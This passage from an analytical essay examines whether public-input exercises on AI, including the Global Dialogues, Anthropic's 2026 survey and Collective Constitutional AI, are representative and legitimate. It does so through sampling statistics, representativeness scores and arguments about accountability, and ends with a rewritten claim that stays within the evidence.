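The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* makes the broadest claim of the three. Banks (2025) goes further, calling the sample "genuinely globally representative" in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*, on Prolific's website.

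Banks explains that Prolific allots places to each region by its share of the world's population, so Southeast Asia, with 8.5 percent of the world's people, gets 8.5 percent of the places. Where Prolific has many members, it also balances the sample by sex and country. Where participants are harder to find, people from any country in the region can take the places on a first-come, first-served basis. One country could therefore supply most of a region's participants, and people who hear of the study early have an advantage, as forum readers did in the open-call example.

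Hadfield (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, measured how closely each round matched the world's population:

score = 1 − ½ × Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is a group's share of the sample and qᵢ its share of the population. A perfect match scores 1. The earlier pool, split 70/30 between two groups that are equal in size in the population, would score 0.8.

On average, the seven rounds scored 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.60 for country, but only 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age. With 2,699 such combinations, even a perfectly allocated sample of 1,000 could score only about 0.79. Hadfield calculates that weighting an average round to match these combinations would reduce its effective sample size to 189. For combinations of country and urban or rural residence, it would fall to about 96 because rural people are so scarce in the sample.

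Hadfield points out that a high score doesn't guarantee accurate estimates, because participants may differ from other people in their demographic group. The World Values Survey, which uses probability samples but covers fewer countries, scores only about 0.20 for country, gender and age, yet its average effective sample size is about 5,700. Hadfield, who works for the Collective Intelligence Project, describes the Global Dialogues as "online purposive sampling", meaning that the organisers deliberately choose which kinds of people to include. This is more accurate than calling them "a representative sample of the globe".

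The difference matters for findings such as the Index's report that two-thirds of people use AI for emotional support at least monthly, because people who take paid online studies may well use AI more than other people do.

### A larger survey in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published the first results of the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 people from YouGov's online panel. The survey set quotas in each state for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity, and weighted the results to match the population aged 16 and over. This fills some of the gaps in Collective Constitutional AI, including the missing data on race. But participants gave their hopes, fears and views on regulation, and did not write rules for a model.

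Anthropic calls the survey "nationally representative" and gives a margin of error of 0.6 percentage points. A random sample of that size would have a margin of 0.43, so the published figure implies a design effect of about 2. The published margin doesn't include bias from who joins the panel. In the opt-in panels that Mercer and colleagues tested, the average error after the best weighting was ten times Anthropic's margin, although YouGov's error may be smaller.

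### Representation and legitimacy

Even a perfect sample would not make a decision legitimate, in the sense that the people affected by the decision have good reason to accept it. In Anthropic's survey, only 15 percent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, but the company can keep making those decisions after publishing the result.

A public-input exercise can also be worthwhile without a representative sample. If one participant explains that a chatbot's tables are unreadable with a screen reader, the company can check. The complaint is equally valid whether 1 percent or 10 percent of users would have made it. Huang and colleagues cite researchers who argue that people harmed by a technology are well placed to recognise the harm. They also cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel's argument for choosing principles through a fair process, and suggest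 that people may accept the results of such a process even when they disagree with those results. The affinity groups that Anthropic considered might have been better at finding neglected problems than a cross-section of Americans.

Deliberation provides another justification, because people can change their minds after hearing one another's reasons. But this gives limited support to Collective Constitutional AI, whose participants voted and wrote statements without discussing them. Huang and colleagues list discussion among the improvements they want.

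Critics worry that companies use such exercises to claim authority they don't have. The organiser usually decides whom to invite, what to ask and which answers to accept, and can then say that it consulted the public. OpenAI made all of these choices in its exercise and did not check its final proposals with the participants. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the work's limitations. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials are making high-stakes decisions without political accountability, and that AI governance must be representative, transparent and accountable. A well-publicised consultation could make people less likely to demand that accountability.

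Participants' approval doesn't answer this criticism. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Prabhu, 2026) reports a study in which 746 people had AI agents deliberate for them. Most would rather have taken part themselves, but they preferred the agents to giving their input to a single AI model. On perceived fairness, the agents closed 82 percent of the gap between the single model and direct participation. Yet in the project's experiments, agents had more influence when instructed to be wordier or less cooperative. A process can therefore seem fair to its participants while giving some of them more influence than others, and their ratings don't show what people outside the process think of it.

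The argument for minority voice is strongest when a company uses public input to find problems or reasons it had missed. It can't support a claim that most people want a particular rule, which requires a sound sample. Neither a sound sample nor a good discussion can give the public power over the company. Landemore and Tang's proposed assembly would be independent of AI companies and national governments, but its authority would depend on whether those companies and governments agreed to follow its decisions.

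### Rewriting one claim

Collective Constitutional AI is documented well enough to test against the three meanings of "representative". If the word means a match on listed traits, the claim is reasonable for age, gender, income and geography. It doesn't cover race, because PureSpectrum's tools did not let the researchers include it.

The claim fails as an estimate of American opinion because the participants' inclusion probabilities are unknown and the screen gave many people no chance of being included. Suppose 40 percent of adults could have passed the screen, and 85 percent of those supported a rule. Support among all adults could then be anywhere from 34 percent, if everyone else opposed the rule, to 94 percent, if everyone else supported it.

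The exercise did better at giving a voice to those who got in. They could propose rules as well as vote, and the final constitution includes a principle about accessibility for disabled people that has no close match in Anthropic's own. But people who didn't discuss AI with friends or family had no say, and neither did anyone outside the United States.

A claim that stays within this evidence might read:

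> In 2023, 1,002 American adults voted on rules for an AI chatbot and could suggest their own. A survey company recruited them, aiming to match the adult population by age, gender, income and geography, but not race. All said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and read news about it. We kept the rules with the strongest support across two opinion groups among these participants. We don't know how many Americans would support those rules.

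Anthropic could make a stronger claim by putting the finished rules to a random sample of adults, without the screen. These adults would only vote, so the off-topic suggestions that led to the screen would not be a problem.
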